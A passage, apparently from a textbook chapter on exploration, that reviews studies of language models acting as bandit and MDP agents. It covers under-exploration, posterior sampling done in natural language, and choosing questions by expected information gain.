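A language model can also be the agent, choosing each action from a prompt that describes the problem and the results so far. Its weights stay fixed. In *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?*, Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 on a bandit problem with five buttons. One button gave a reward with probability 0.6 and the others with probability 0.4.

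With the most basic prompt, GPT-4 behaved much like a greedy agent. In over 60% of the 500-round runs, it chose the best button only a few times and then never again. Some other combinations of model and prompt failed in the opposite way, choosing all the buttons about equally often throughout.

The only combination that explored well was GPT-4 with a hint to explore, a summary of each button's trials and average reward, and an instruction to reason step by step. Its rewards were comparable to those of Thompson sampling, but it failed without the summary. The counts and averages are all that an agent needs to remember in this bandit, and with the summary GPT-4 didn't have to work them out itself. A problem with many different inputs may have no such short summary.

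Language models still explore too little in newer tests. *Failing to Explore* (2026) gave them interactive tasks with a limited number of attempts, and simple explore-then-exploit programs beat them on every task. When searching for the highest point of a function, models often settled on a local peak early and spent most of their remaining attempts near it. The detailed analysis covers Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model from 2024, so it may not describe the strongest current models.

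*Semantic Bandits* (Austin, Suleman and Cheung, 2026) found that language models explore less when the actions' labels suggest which action is good. This improves performance if the labels fit the rewards and severely harms it if they do not. A misleading label acts like a confident but wrong prior, and an agent that explores little is slow to correct it.

### Posterior sampling in words

Instead of hoping that a language model will explore by itself, a designer can have it carry out the steps of a known algorithm. Arumugam and Griffiths (2025), in *Toward Efficient Exploration by Large Language Model Agents*, did this for posterior sampling in MDPs. They divided the work among three language models:

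- The sampler reads a text that describes what the agent knows and how uncertain it is, and writes one plausible hypothesis about the environment.
- The actor follows the best policy under that hypothesis for a whole episode.
- The updater rewrites the text to take account of the results.

The algorithm produces the exploration, so the prompts don't include instructions to explore. The text can also describe beliefs that have no standard distribution, such as beliefs about the possible causes of a customer's technical problem.

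On the same kind of five-button bandit, GPT-4o kept correct counts when the initial text described each button's prior as $\text{Beta}(1,1)$. Its sampling was less reliable than its counting. At a temperature of 1, the usual setting for randomness, the sampled hypotheses often favoured the button with the most successes, and the agent became nearly greedy. At 1.2, the agent had lower regret than ordinary Thompson sampling over 100 rounds. Because the comparison used only 20 runs, it is stronger evidence about how the agent explores than about which method is better.

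In a second task, the agent had eight attempts to find a three-digit code with no repeated digits. After each digit, it learned whether the digit was in the right place, elsewhere in the code or absent. In a third task, it played a version of the word game Wordle. Posterior sampling had the lowest regret among the language-model agents on both tasks. In Wordle, the best competing agent did not significantly outperform posterior sampling with GPT-4o, even when it used a stronger reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1.

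Environments with random transitions were harder. In RiverSwim, an agent can swim upstream against a current for a reward of 1 or stay downstream for 0.005. Each stroke upstream succeeds 35% of the time. With three states, GPT-4o failed, while o1-mini, an early reasoning model, did about as well as ordinary posterior sampling. With four states, o1-mini failed too. The written posterior kept assigning probability to transitions that do not exist, and the actor often chose badly even when the hypothesis was accurate. Arumugam and Griffiths expect stronger models to reduce these errors.

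A poor prior causes a different failure. In the customer-service task, GPT-4o first listed possible causes of a problem, and its lists sometimes omitted the true cause. With these lists, posterior sampling had no clear advantage over the other agents, but it was far ahead when the list was guaranteed to include the true cause.

The agent also inherits the weakness of Thompson sampling, which only tries actions that might be the best. Suppose it knows the first two digits of the code and has six candidates for the third. If it enters only codes that could be correct, it tests one candidate at a time and needs 3.5 attempts on average. Entering three candidates at once cannot open the lock, but it shows whether each of them is in the code and lowers the average to 2.5 attempts.

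Arumugam and Griffiths therefore built an information-directed version in which language models estimate the regret and information gain of each action. It found the code faster than posterior sampling. On the earlier bandit problem with ten ordinary actions and one that reveals the best of them, it took the revealing action first in all ten runs, which the Thompson sampling version never did.

### Choosing questions by simulating answers

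In *Adaptive Elicitation of Latent Information Using Natural Language*, Wang, Zollo and colleagues (2025) apply the idea of generating missing outcomes to learning about a person, where the actions are questions. They train a language model on past people's answers, in random order, to predict each answer from the earlier ones. For a new person, the model simulates possible answers to each candidate question, and the agent asks the question with the highest expected information gain about the answers it wants to predict.

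Suppose 80% of students understand decimals. They answer a decimal question correctly with probability 0.9, and the others do so with probability 0.2, so the forecast for a new student is 0.76. Before predicting the answer to one such question, the agent can ask either another decimal question or a question about whole numbers, which also has a forecast of 0.76. If the whole-number answer is unrelated to understanding decimals, it leaves the forecast for the decimal question unchanged. A correct answer to the other decimal question raises that forecast to 0.86, and a wrong one lowers it to 0.43. On average, the forecast changes most for the minority of students who do not understand decimals.

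Wang and colleagues tested the method on the game of Twenty Questions, political opinion polls and school mathematics. In each of 10,000 trials, the agent could choose from 20 questions and had to predict the answers to five others. The model, a fine-tuned Llama with eight billion parameters, predicted the answers better than two baselines on all three datasets, and its probabilities stayed well calibrated as it learned more.

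The advantage over asking random questions was largest for unusual answers (given by fewer than 30% of people). In the game and the mathematics test, the relative gain in accuracy was more than ten times as large for these answers as for all answers, and in the opinion polls it was five times as large. Planning several questions ahead worked better than choosing one at a time, as one would expect from the earlier example of the two genes.

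All of this depends on the quality of the simulated answers. When Wang and colleagues used the original Llama model, without training it on past answers, choosing questions by expected information made predictions worse. After three questions in the game, accuracy on unusual answers was almost 15% lower than with random questions.
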